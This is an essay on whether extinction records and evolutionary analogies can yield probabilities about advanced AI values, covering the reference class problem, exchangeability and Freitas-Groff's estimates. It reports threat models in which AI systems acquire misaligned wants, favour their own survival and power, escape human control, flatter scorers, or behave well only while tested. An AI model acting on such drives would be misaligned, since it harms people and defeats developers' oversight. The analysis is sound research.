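# Whether base rates from biological species can justify probabilities about the values of AI systems

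## How species are used as evidence about AI values

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence often use evidence from biology. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, traces this practice to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day stand above people as people stand above horses and dogs. Current arguments start from narrower facts: humans have driven other species to extinction, natural selection produced humans who want many things besides descendants, and competition among living things often favours the selfish. People have concluded from each of these facts that advanced AI systems will probably have values that endanger humans. Optimists use biology too. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, cited in the same paper, argued in 2019 that machines have no evolutionary past and so need not share the human desire for dominance.

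Here, an AI system's values are the stable tendencies that explain which outcomes it brings about across many situations. A system can have values in this sense without having feelings. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it but always plays to win. Researchers disagree about whether current language models have tendencies this stable. A system is misaligned if it has values that conflict with what its developers intended.

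### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

Suppose a couple expect a new kitchen in six weeks. They have a schedule, trust their builder, and can explain why each step should go smoothly. A friend ignores all of this and asks about the last twenty kitchens on their street, fourteen of which were finished late.

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a group of cases, used as a starting probability for a new case. Here it is fourteen in twenty, or 70 percent. The group, in this case the twenty kitchens, is called the reference class. The friend is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The couple can still adjust the figure (perhaps their builder has already bought all the materials), but they start from 70 percent instead of their own optimism. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and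 Takeover*, recommends that forecasts about AI also start from a base rate and then adjust it, partly because the best forecasters tend to work this way. However, the kitchen also belongs to the group of jobs this builder has done, which may have a quite different record. The two frequencies don't show which group to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

Nobody has built a superhuman AI, so anyone who wants a record of past cases has to take it from some other kind of thing, and living species are an obvious source. Applying a finding about one kind of system to another is called transfer. Someone who used good statistics on how long swallows take to build their nests to predict the length of a kitchen renovation would still have to explain why nests and kitchens run late for the same reasons.

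### What shapes an animal's drives and a model's behaviour

In natural selection, a population changes because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Boudry and Friederich give the standard conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ in their traits, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. According to Futuyma (2004), this process, together with the origin of genetic variation, is enough to explain the complex adaptations of organisms.

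Genes vary, and some of the variation changes how an animal's nervous system grows, and with it what the animal finds pleasant or frightening. Animals whose tastes happen to lead them to food and mates leave more young, so those tastes spread. No step in this process puts a goal into an animal. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) illustrates this with sugar. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but they evolved a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that liking but supplies no energy. Biologists call an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies passed on through relatives it helps, its inclusive genetic fitness. Selection favours whatever raised this fitness in past environments, and the animal doesn't need to have any idea of it.

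A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input into an output. Developers usually train one by gradient descent: they adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers a measured error. In symbols it is hardly more than

new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. The weights start out random and the computer repeats the adjustment an enormous number of times. For a language model the first stage of training uses a vast body of human writing, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next.

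In reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the model writes whole answers or attempts whole tasks, and the result is scored by a person, a second model trained on people's judgments, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. The training procedure then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the people doing the scoring like flattery, the model becomes more likely to flatter, even if the developers didn't want it to. As with the taste for sugar, the process favours certain behaviour, and with it whatever internal tendencies produce that behaviour. But the two processes also differ a great deal. Selection changes the genes from which each new brain has to develop and learn afresh, while gradient descent directly changes the numbers that produce the model's answers.

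### Four arguments from species

The gorilla comparison is about what happens when a more capable species appears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence (book description on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence*, 2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In written testimony to the US Senate, he asked how people can keep power forever over entities that will become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

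Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make what can be called the evolution argument. Natural selection favoured only genetic fitness, yet it produced humans, who use contraception and eat junk food. Similarly, they argue, developers who train an AI system to behave helpfully should expect it to acquire other wants, which lead to helpful behaviour during training but may not afterwards. They summarise the argument in the title of the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "You Don't Get What You Train For".

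Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AI systems that put their own survival and power first. His reasoning is that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection because models vary, people copy and modify the ones that do well, and the fitter ones spread. His slides in *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) go through these conditions.

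The control argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He points out that less intelligent beings almost never control more intelligent ones, and ZME Science quotes him as knowing of roughly one exception, a baby controlling its mother. According to *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), he told reporters in August 2026 that he doubts people can keep control of smarter systems simply by outthinking them.

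All four end in a warning, and it is easy to treat them as one argument with four illustrations. They rest on different observations.

| Argument | Outcome observed | Number of cases | Assumed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla comparison | Other species lose land, numbers or existence | Many species displaced, very few doing the displacing | Greater capability, used for conflicting ends |
| Evolution argument | A mind wants something other than what selection favoured | One, if only general intelligence counts | Selection acts on behaviour and shapes wants only indirectly |
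| Selfishness argument | Creatures favour their own survival and reproduction | A vast number of living things, with cooperative exceptions | Competition among variants that leave copies |
| Control argument | The more intelligent party is in charge | A set of pairs that nobody has listed, with one agreed exception | The more intelligent party outthinks the other |

Only the evolution and selfishness arguments are directly about values. The other two concern who ends up in charge, which is poor evidence of what the stronger party wants. AI Frontiers gives the example of orangutans. Most people bear them no ill will and would like them to thrive, yet people clear their forests because they want the land. The gorilla comparison doesn't require hostility either. Inferring an AI system's values from these comparisons therefore requires a further premise about what the system would pursue and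 why it would give human welfare so little weight.

A count of the species that humans have displaced can be very high, but it still describes what only one species did. The evolution argument also rests on a single case, though more openly. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist says he keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only known example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Hinton's count of exceptions depends on what he allows as control. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he raises Covid as a possible second exception but dismisses it because a virus causes havoc without making decisions about what should happen. A looser definition would include both Covid and the parasites that steer their hosts' behaviour. He also grants that mother and baby, his one exception,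 are not so far apart in intelligence, which makes the case less useful as a guide to a much wider gap.

Because the assumed causes differ, an objection can weaken one argument without affecting another. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and that breeders can select for docility. If they are right, the selfishness argument is much weaker. The gorilla comparison is unaffected, because a system could take resources from people to pursue almost any goal, however it acquired that goal. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as a separate argument, called instrumental convergence. It holds that staying in operation and gathering resources help with nearly every goal, so a capable system may do both without any history of natural selection.

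Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares question the comparison between evolution and AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while selection only changes how common inherited traits are. He denies that AI training works this way. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values. Hinton could accept both points and still ask for a second example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one.

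The evolution argument and the selfishness argument are slightly in tension, because Hendrycks needs selection to be good at producing creatures that look after their own propagation, while Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be bad at producing creatures that care about propagation. The two can be reconciled, since a drive for status or survival may have served fitness well for a very long time without being a desire for fitness. An early essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences shows how odd a creature with a pure desire for fitness would be, eating only because it had reasoned that food was necessary for reproduction. But anyone who uses both arguments needs to explain which drives selection reliably instils and which it does not, and cannot do so just by pointing out that humans evolved.

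### Possibility, mechanism and probability

Biology can do three different jobs in these arguments, and they call for very different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding use of species as evidence is to show that something is possible. Evolution rewards reproduction, so a single person using contraception refutes a developer's belief that a process which rewards one thing must produce a mind that wants that thing. This holds whether or not humans are typical, and however many other species there are. Similarly, a baby's control over its mother refutes the belief that a less intelligent being can never control a more intelligent one. Such examples support only a modest conclusion, since many possible things never happen.

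Biology can also suggest mechanisms that might operate in machines. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple, barely adequate solutions first and then build on them, so the result is a stand-in for the intended goal. If this is true of deep learning, it would be true even if humans had never evolved, so researchers can use the animal case to decide where to look but need evidence from machines. A mechanism can also be reassuring. Hinton proposes that developers copy the maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025). At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother might wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but would not want to lose the instinct because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, 2026). A superintelligence able to rewrite its own code might likewise choose to keep its concern for people.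 Facts about mothers don't show whether anyone can build such concern into a machine.

The third use of species is to supply a probability, and only this use needs a base rate. One can argue that humans displaced other species, so AI might displace humans, without counting any species. Arguing that AI will probably displace humans requires a count and a reason to put AI systems in the same class as the species counted.

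Many of the probabilities in this debate are judgments rather than base rates. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act soon. The document that contains this figure also contains the evolution argument, but a single case cannot yield such a frequency, and they do not claim that it does. Hinton has long put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him saying that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, as a 10 percent chance of a crash would be to someone about to board a bus. These may be good judgments, but species comparisons could neither produce nor refute them.

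Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from superhuman AI using frequencies, which to his knowledge nobody had done before. He asked what share of species die out because a newly capable species arises, and also looked at the records of several other classes, including past inventions, governments and corporations, and defective products. He noted that most arguments about superhuman AI are really about intelligence, so they should also hold for intelligent animals, but that the biological causes of extinction may have little to do with what an AI system would do. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He calls the exercise rough, and says that the more weight one gives to what humans have done to animals, the more worried one should be.

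## When a frequency in one group supports a probability about a new case

The reference class problem is one reason Freitas-Groff's estimates vary so widely. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who wrote about it in 1866.

Venn's example concerns John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both figures apply to Smith, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. They are also consistent with each other, and both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died in Madeira or nearly all recovered. Most doctors would go by Smith's illness rather than his nationality, and Venn thought that sensible, but he pointed out that this preference comes from knowledge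 about health and not from the two figures.

Hans Reichenbach put the problem in its standard form in 1949, and it applies to machines as much as to patients. Like Smith, an AI system built ten years from now will belong to more than one group. It will be a product of optimisation, as humans are, and something people selected for its usefulness, as sheepdogs are. Perhaps most products of optimisation are dangerous to anyone who obstructs them, while most things people select for usefulness are not.

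Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem isn't limited to frequentism, the view that a probability is nothing more than a frequency in some class, because versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist theories of probability have reference class problems of their own. Propensities, for example, are the tendencies of a physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. A woman who has diabetes and is also an athlete is an instance of several set-ups, each with its own tendency to end in a heart attack. People who put a 20 percent chance on an AI disaster usually mean how confident they are, not a frequency, but if Hájek is right, they still face a reference class problem.

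Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Bruno de Finetti required only that these be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, so that no series of bets based on them guarantees a loss. Devanesan notes that a person could then give a 99 percent chance to the sun exploding tomorrow, as long as they gave 1 percent to its not exploding. Ruling this out means requiring beliefs to fit the evidence, including frequencies, and then specifying which frequencies. Hájek argues that a subjectivist must either permit almost any belief, which leaves it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions, or constrain belief and face the reference class problem.

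Hájek thought he could dissolve half of the problem by taking conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. The same AI system can then, without contradiction, have one probability of being dangerous given that it is a product of optimisation and a different one given that people chose it for its usefulness. Hájek conceded that a person deciding whether to build the system still needs to know which of these probabilities to act on.

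### Rules for choosing a class

If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, and nothing else is known about the neighbour's dog Flint, it seems reasonable to give a 5 percent chance to Flint's having fleas. Philosophers call this step direct inference. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, states it with a condition attached. Write freq(T | R) for the share of class R that has trait T. Then:

- If freq(T | R) = u and the object c belongs to R, there is a reason to set the probability that c has T at u.
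- That reason fails if c is also known to belong to a smaller class R′ inside R, and freq(T | R′) differs from u.

The second clause is subset defeat, a term Thorn takes from John Pollock. If Flint is a dachshund and dachshunds have a different rate of fleas, the rate for dogs in general no longer applies to Flint. Together the two clauses amount to Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class for which one has a reliable frequency.

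Reichenbach's advice is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a future superhuman AI system, the narrowest obvious class is superhuman AI systems, which has no members. The class of present-day language models has members, but researchers dispute whether any of them has values in the relevant sense. The numbers become large only in a class as broad as "minds that some optimisation process produced", and nearly all of its members are animals. Reichenbach's advice therefore seems to favour this broad, mixed class, which appears to support the argument from species.

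An example that Thorn adapts from Pollock suggests otherwise. At least 90 percent of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. So at least 9/11 of the creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly, even if no sea tortoise can. Herman is a sea tortoise and therefore belongs to this combined class. Suppose nobody has figures for sea tortoises alone, so no narrower frequency defeats the inference. Herman would then get an 82 percent chance of being able to fly, which seems wrong.

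A frequency found among birds clearly doesn't support a probability about Herman, a sea tortoise, just because he belongs to the class of things that are birds or sea tortoises. On Thorn's diagnosis, direct inference assumes that the object is in relevant respects indistinguishable from the other members of the class, but here the whole statistic comes from birds, and Herman is known not to be one. An inference from species to AI systems has the same problem. Defenders of the evolution argument use the class of minds that optimisation produced, which has no "or" in it and sounds like a natural kind, but a rate for that class would still come entirely from living things, and the AI system is known not to be one.

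People can still form reasonable opinions about what they have not observed, as ornithologists who had only caught European swans could about Asian ones. But the ornithologists would be generalising from the part of a class they had examined to a part they had not, which is different from direct inference, where we apply a known frequency to one more member. Venn held that we must first use induction to decide whether a proportion holds beyond the cases observed, and only then apply probability. The argument from species needs this inductive step first, and direct inference can't supply it.

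Thorn has a second example, about urns, that bears on what developers know. Of all the balls in a company's urns, 51 percent are red, and somebody holds a ball from an urn of exactly one hundred. A probability of 51 percent that the ball is red is so far quite right. Then an unusual light reveals that forty-nine balls in this urn are white, and reveals nothing about the colours of the rest. Red can now make up at most 51 percent of the urn and may make up much less. Thorn argues that 51 percent has become unreasonable even though no better figure has replaced it, since the urn is no longer an unexceptional sample of the company's urns. (The theories of Pollock and Henry Kyburg, he says, would leave the figure in place.)

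When a company tests its AI models and discards the ones that behave badly, its developers can't say what share of the remaining models have bad values, because a model might behave well only during testing. But they know enough to stop treating the remaining models as a random sample of everything optimisation has produced.

Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard. A reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the frequency of the outcome. If swans of every region, age and sex are white equally often, the class of swans is homogeneous for whiteness. A class broad enough to contain both tigers and chatbots is unlikely to be homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert (2025) also point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that no finite amount of data can verify homogeneity, because Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the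 class.

In the case of John Smith, two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Reichenbach advised forming no judgment there. Thorn considers this safe but sometimes too strict, because if the rates in the two classes are 40 and 60 percent and no other frequency is relevant, a probability somewhere between them seems reasonable. With rates of 10 and 90 percent, the same policy would narrow the probability very little. Even an interval may not be justified. Devanesan describes a patient who takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. The effects may add up, cancel out or do harm in combination, and he thinks that without evidence about the interaction, no probability is rational to adopt. Optimisation and human selection for usefulness could interact just as unpredictably. Developers who reward pleasing behaviour might get systems that are safer than wild animals, or ones that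 are only better at seeming safe.

### Many predictions and a single one

Statistical methods can help with this problem when there are many cases. A hospital might have two models that predict which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. Both could match the recorded readmission rates in every group of patients anyone has checked, yet often disagree about individual patients. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure that brings the two models' predictions into agreement.

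The hospital forms two groups of patients: those to whom model A gives a clearly higher probability than model B, and those to whom B gives a clearly higher one. If disagreements are common, at least one group is fairly large. That group is a new reference class, and the models' average predictions for it differ, so they can't both match its actual readmission rate. The hospital looks up that rate, corrects whichever model was wrong, and repeats the process. Every correction lowers a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops, with the models nearly agreeing about almost all patients. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, starting from a squared error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients would be enough to bring the models within five percentage points of each other on 95 percent of patients.

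If two models fit the evidence equally well but disagree on a large share of cases, new outcomes will therefore soon rule out at least one of them, provided that outcomes keep arriving. This improves on the older discussion, which treated each prediction in isolation. It might well help someone forecast how a chatbot will behave over a million conversations.

If one forecaster relies on the record of wild species and another on the record of domestic animals, they may disagree about the first superhuman AI system. Their region of disagreement then contains only that system, which has no outcome yet, so they have nothing to check their forecasts against. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the problem remains unsolved for individual cases. They use the example of a life insurance customer, Alice. If everyone in her reference class must be identical to her in every way, the class is empty,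 and any way of filling it requires choosing which of her features to ignore.

### Exchangeability

To generalise from species to machines, we need to say how alike the two are. Statisticians can do this precisely using exchangeability, an idea that goes back to de Finetti. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) applies it to combining medical studies. A researcher treats the effects in a set of studies as exchangeable if they expect the effects to be similar but not identical, and have no prior reason to expect any particular one to be larger than any other. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the effects, p(θ₁, …, θₖ), stays the same under any reordering of the labels 1 to k.

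Anyone who makes this judgment can, under broad conditions, treat the k quantities as independent draws from one common distribution of unknown shape. They can then learn about that distribution from the quantities already measured and apply what they learn to the next one. They don't have to believe that the studies were actually sampled at random. Higgins and colleagues count this as an advantage, because researchers design each study in light of earlier ones and never sample studies at random. The same advantage matters here, because natural selection is not a random draw from a population of ways to make minds.

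Studies are no longer exchangeable if a researcher believes that a known difference between them affects the result, because shuffling their labels would then change the probabilities the researcher assigns. An AI system and a biological species are not exchangeable for the same reason, since everyone in the debate thinks that how a mind came about might affect its values.

The *kinds of process* that form values might still be exchangeable, however. Somebody who knew only that there are several such processes, including natural selection and machine training, and had no idea which tend to give worse results, could treat their rates as draws from a common distribution. But people may not be that ignorant. Collier, who stresses that language models learn from human writing, expects machine training to do better than the comparison with evolution suggests. Higgins and colleagues allow for such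 beliefs with partial exchangeability, in which the quantities are exchangeable after subtracting the effect of the known difference. This requires knowing the size of that effect. Natural selection doesn't train on text, so no count of species can show how much training on text helps or hurts.

### A two-level model

But a forecaster who grants exchangeability between kinds of process can use a short calculation to find how much a count of species should affect a probability about AI.

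Let each kind of value-forming process have its own rate at which it produces minds with some dangerous trait. It is convenient to replace the rate p by its log-odds, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a rate of 50 percent, about 2.2 for 90 percent and about 4.6 for 99 percent. Log-odds can take any value, so adding variation to them never produces a rate above 100 percent. The model has two levels:

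- Across kinds of process, θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ².
- Within natural selection, a count of species gives an estimate y of that process's θ, with standard error s.

The between-kind variance, τ², measures how much the rate differs from one kind of value-forming process to another. It does not depend on how much species differ from one another.

The forecaster wants θ for machine training and has only y. The estimate misses natural selection's true θ by an error with variance s². Natural selection's θ in turn lies some distance from the general mean μ, with variance τ². If the forecaster has no prior opinion about μ (a flat prior, in the jargon), then μ is centred on y with variance s² + τ². Machine training has its own departure from μ, which adds τ² once more. So the prediction for machine training is centred on y, with

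variance = s² + 2τ².

*Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) derives this formula for the case where one medical trial has to inform another. Counting more species reduces s, nearly to zero if there are enough of them, but does not change τ. The reduction in s is slower than the raw count suggests, because related species inherit traits from common ancestors.

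Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of species have the trait and that there are so many species that s is close to zero. If τ is 0.3, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, and the 95 percent interval for machine training's rate runs from about 80 to 95 percent, so the species rate is a good guide. If τ is 1.5, the interval runs from about 12 to 99.8 percent, which excludes very little. In terms of odds, two kinds of process typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 when τ is 0.3 and about 8 when τ is 1.5. Neither value of τ is obviously absurd.

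We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many independent AI systems, observed directly and with their values somehow known, would give an estimate as precise as the prediction from species. The table gives this number for several species counts, treating every species as an independent case.

| Species counted, 90% with the trait | Interval if τ = 0.3 | Worth in AI systems | Interval if τ = 1.5 | Worth in AI systems |
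|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% to 96% | 38 | 12% to 99.8% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 80% to 95% | 61 | 12% to 99.8% | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 80% to 95% | 62 | 12% to 99.8% | 2.5 |

With the larger τ, all the species in the world provide about as much evidence as two and a half AI systems would. The normal approximation is rough at such small numbers, but even with a better one, the other nine thousand-odd species would add little. Surveying another ten thousand species would only add to the one part of the evidence that is already good enough.

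Higgins and colleagues show how easily a precise average can hide this kind of spread. They take eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no sign of differing by more than chance. They then construct eighty artificial studies with wildly different results, chosen so that the usual analysis gives the same average and standard error. A doctor who saw only those two numbers could not tell whether the result at the next hospital would be predictable, as in the real trials, or could be almost anything, as in the artificial studies.

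### Where a value for τ could come from

The value of τ can't be estimated from species alone, because τ measures how much the rate differs between kinds of process, and all species come from one kind, natural selection. Röver and Friede show that, with a flat prior on the mean, a single source leaves opinion about τ unchanged. The variation in the rate between, say, mammals and insects shouldn't be used as τ, because both are products of natural selection. Their rates could differ slightly while those from natural selection and gradient descent differed enormously, or the other way round. Adding a second kind of process wouldn't settle the value of τ either, since Röver and Friede recommend an informative prior for τ whenever there are fewer than three sources.

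Venn made a related objection to inference from one instance. The economist Stanley Jevons had held that a person who sees a shark for the first time, and notices a pilot fish with it, should give odds of two to one that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what counted as the same thing happening again, and whether the latitude, the season or the species of shark mattered. If we count whole processes, natural selection is also a single instance, no matter how many species it has produced.

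Medicine regularly faces this situation and has ways to handle it. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018) describes how Schoenfeld and colleagues used data from adults to support a trial in children and set the variance between the two by judgment.

Röver and Friede give an example from Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. A randomised trial of ramipril in children recruited only 20 patients, but its planners had arranged for the analysis to include observational data on 70 more, from an open-label arm and a cohort that recorded the natural course of the disease. The analysts didn't know how far the observational and randomised results would differ, so they gave τ a prior that covers moderate and fairly large differences. With this prior, the 70 patients counted for about as much as 26. They would have counted for about 46 with a prior half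 as wide, and about 13 with one twice as wide.

Borrowing still cut the width of the trial's interval by a third, which would otherwise have required more than twenty extra patients with a rare disease. A single source from a different population can therefore be good evidence, and anyone who rejects the argument from species merely because machines are not animals would have to reject this evidence too. But the analysts based their prior on knowing what counts as a large difference between studies of this sort, and nobody has comparable experience with processes that form values. A case for a small τ therefore has to rest on a comparison of how those processes work, which adding more animal species would not provide.

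### Whether a poor base rate beats none

A defender of base rates can accept all of this and still reply that a forecaster needs a starting estimate. The defender can argue that people will have to make decisions about AI before anyone solves the reference class problem, and that a rough figure from real creatures is surely better than one based on nothing.

This is partly right. Devanesan agrees that a person who knows only the frequency in one class can do no better than match it. The two-level model also gives a definite probability for a single new system, however large τ is. That probability is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. With the invented species rate of 90 percent, it is about 89 percent when τ is 0.3, about 79 percent when τ is 1.5 and about 68 percent when τ is 3. It moves only slowly towards 50 percent as the processes become less alike,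 so a forecaster who accepted the model would be wrong to ignore the species rate.

The reply fails because "none" is inaccurate. Besides the record of wild species, anyone who thinks about AI knows that people built the system, what it learned from, and how other inventions and domesticated creatures turned out. Devanesan's concession no longer applies once other relevant classes are available. Some starting point is necessary, but it doesn't have to be the species rate, so a defender of that rate has to say why it should come first.

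The flat prior assumes that the forecaster had no opinion about value-forming processes in general before looking at animals, which keeps her prediction centred on the species rate even when τ is very large. Suppose instead that she had a mild opinion, centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. With τ at 1.5 and s near zero, the species count and her earlier opinion get equal weight, and the centre of her prediction falls from 90 to 75 percent. The same discount applies to reassuring rates, so an optimist who found that 90 percent of some group of animals are gentle with their young would have to apply it before concluding anything about AI systems.

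The probability alone doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. A forecaster who reaches 79 percent with τ at 1.5 should revise her estimate substantially after a few good observations of AI systems. One who reaches 89 percent with τ at 0.3 should revise hers much less, because her prior carries as much weight as observations of about sixty systems.

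## Counts across species and what they measure

Freitas-Groff looks at how often the arrival of a newly capable species kills off others, using four groups of newcomers: humans, great apes, primates in general, and invasive mammals, such as the rats and cats that people have carried to remote islands. He includes invasive mammals, even if they are no cleverer than the local animals, because they suddenly bring abilities that those animals have never faced.

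### From the megafauna to a probability

Freitas-Groff's largest figures come from the megafauna, big animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About half of all megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived, so if humans are the only newcomers counted, the rate is 50 percent. But he thinks other apes are arguably intelligent too, and as far as he knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so he divides by eight and gets an average of 6.25 percent of megafauna species wiped out per great ape species. The average over all 450 or so primate species is 0.11 percent.

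He does the same with other records of human damage. For genera (groups of closely related species), he divides by the four great ape genera and by the 72 primate genera.

| What died out, or will | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
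| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Invasive mammals do far less harm per species. Each introduced predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced herbivores do not raise it. Over the long run, the average invasive mammal may account for the loss of about 0.31 percent of species.

Fourteen of the seventeen figures on the full list are the record of a single species, *Homo sapiens*, divided by various numbers. The unweighted average of all seventeen is about 12 percent. The four figures for humans alone make up more than four-fifths of the sum.

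Freitas-Groff starts by weighting the figures equally, then gives less weight to those that largely repeat one another and sometimes more to one he finds especially convincing. He averages them in two ways, using the ordinary arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of their odds. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the odds together and taking the root, gives small figures much more influence. For 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 19 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to about 4 percent.

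He also has to turn a record of many thousands of years into a forecast for fifty. An AI system might act much faster than a species spreads, so on one assumption he measures its time in computations instead of years. The system then does as much computation in fifty years as humanity had done by the time it caused its damage, and the human figures apply in full. On the other assumption, the system moves no faster than an animal species, and the human figures count as zero because humans had exterminated almost nothing fifty years after they evolved. He gives the two assumptions equal weight. In his summary, the fifty-year rate is 6.69 percent by the arithmetic mean and 0.524 percent by the geometric mean, but in the detailed part of the document the figures are 8.24 and 0.907 percent.

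The choice between averages therefore changes the answer about thirteenfold. The arithmetic mean is defensible. If each figure is the chance of extinction on one view of which newcomers an AI system resembles, the overall chance is the arithmetic mean of the figures, weighted by how plausible each view is. A geometric mean is more natural for combining several people's noisy guesses at the same number, but the 50 percent for humans and the 0.11 percent for primates are estimates of different quantities.

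Of the five classes that Freitas-Groff uses for extinction, species have the highest fifty-year arithmetic mean, and he gives them the most weight. This is a large part of why his range for human extinction by 2070 reaches 1 in 6.

### Which newcomer, which victim

The 6.25 percent average combines one ape species with a record of 50 percent and seven with a record of zero, so it is only useful to someone who can't say whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or more like an orangutan. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Carlsmith is responding to the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.

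Carlsmith's example shows that greater intelligence isn't enough to give one species power over another, but it is weaker evidence that a superhuman AI would be harmless. Humans had something that chimpanzees lack, perhaps the ability to pass on and improve techniques over many generations, and a machine that outdid people at science and engineering would presumably have it too. In that case, the seven zeros are irrelevant and the 50 percent stands. If human power came instead from things like hands, large populations and living all over the world, a machine might lack some of them, and the zeros would be somewhat relevant. A forecaster therefore has to decide what made humans powerful before choosing a column of the table.

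Choosing which species to compare with humans as potential victims is a similar problem, though it attracts less attention. Humans count as megafauna by weight under the usual definitions, and they breed slowly, as mammoths did. But they also number in the billions and live on every continent, which makes them more like rats, and rats have benefited greatly from the arrival of humans. The projected loss for all mammals is less than a third of the loss among the megafauna. The rate for a species as widespread as humans is probably lower still, at least if the newcomer is no more capable than humans were.

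The megafauna figure is disputed. It covers losses between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, a period that includes the end of the last ice age, and researchers have argued for decades over how many of these losses the climate caused. Temperature and vegetation changed across whole continents, and in parts of northern Eurasia some large animals seem to have declined along with their habitat. Researchers who blame hunters reply that the same animals had survived earlier warm periods. They also point to New Zealand, where the giant flightless moa died out within a few centuries of people's arrival, long after the ice age. If humans caused only half of the losses, the human rate would fall to 25 percent and the great ape average to about 3 percent, a modest change compared with the 450-fold difference between the human and primate columns.

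Freitas-Groff doesn't have a strong view on whether the species figures are too high or too low as a guide to AI. He leans towards too low because he suspects that absolute intelligence matters, as well as the gap in intelligence between newcomer and victim. But he notes a consideration on the other side, which is that humans may get to design the AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

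### Extinction without hostility

These counts measure what newcomers did to other species, not what the newcomers wanted. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that disease, predation and over-harvesting seem to drive many extinctions and may be irrelevant to AI. He doesn't think this difference rules out the comparison, because he sees all three as cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem and using it without regard for its neighbours, and an AI system might treat people the same way.

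That is a reasonable defence of the counts as evidence about what a capable and indifferent newcomer does. But it assumes indifference, and a base rate for an AI system's values was supposed to help settle whether the system would be indifferent.

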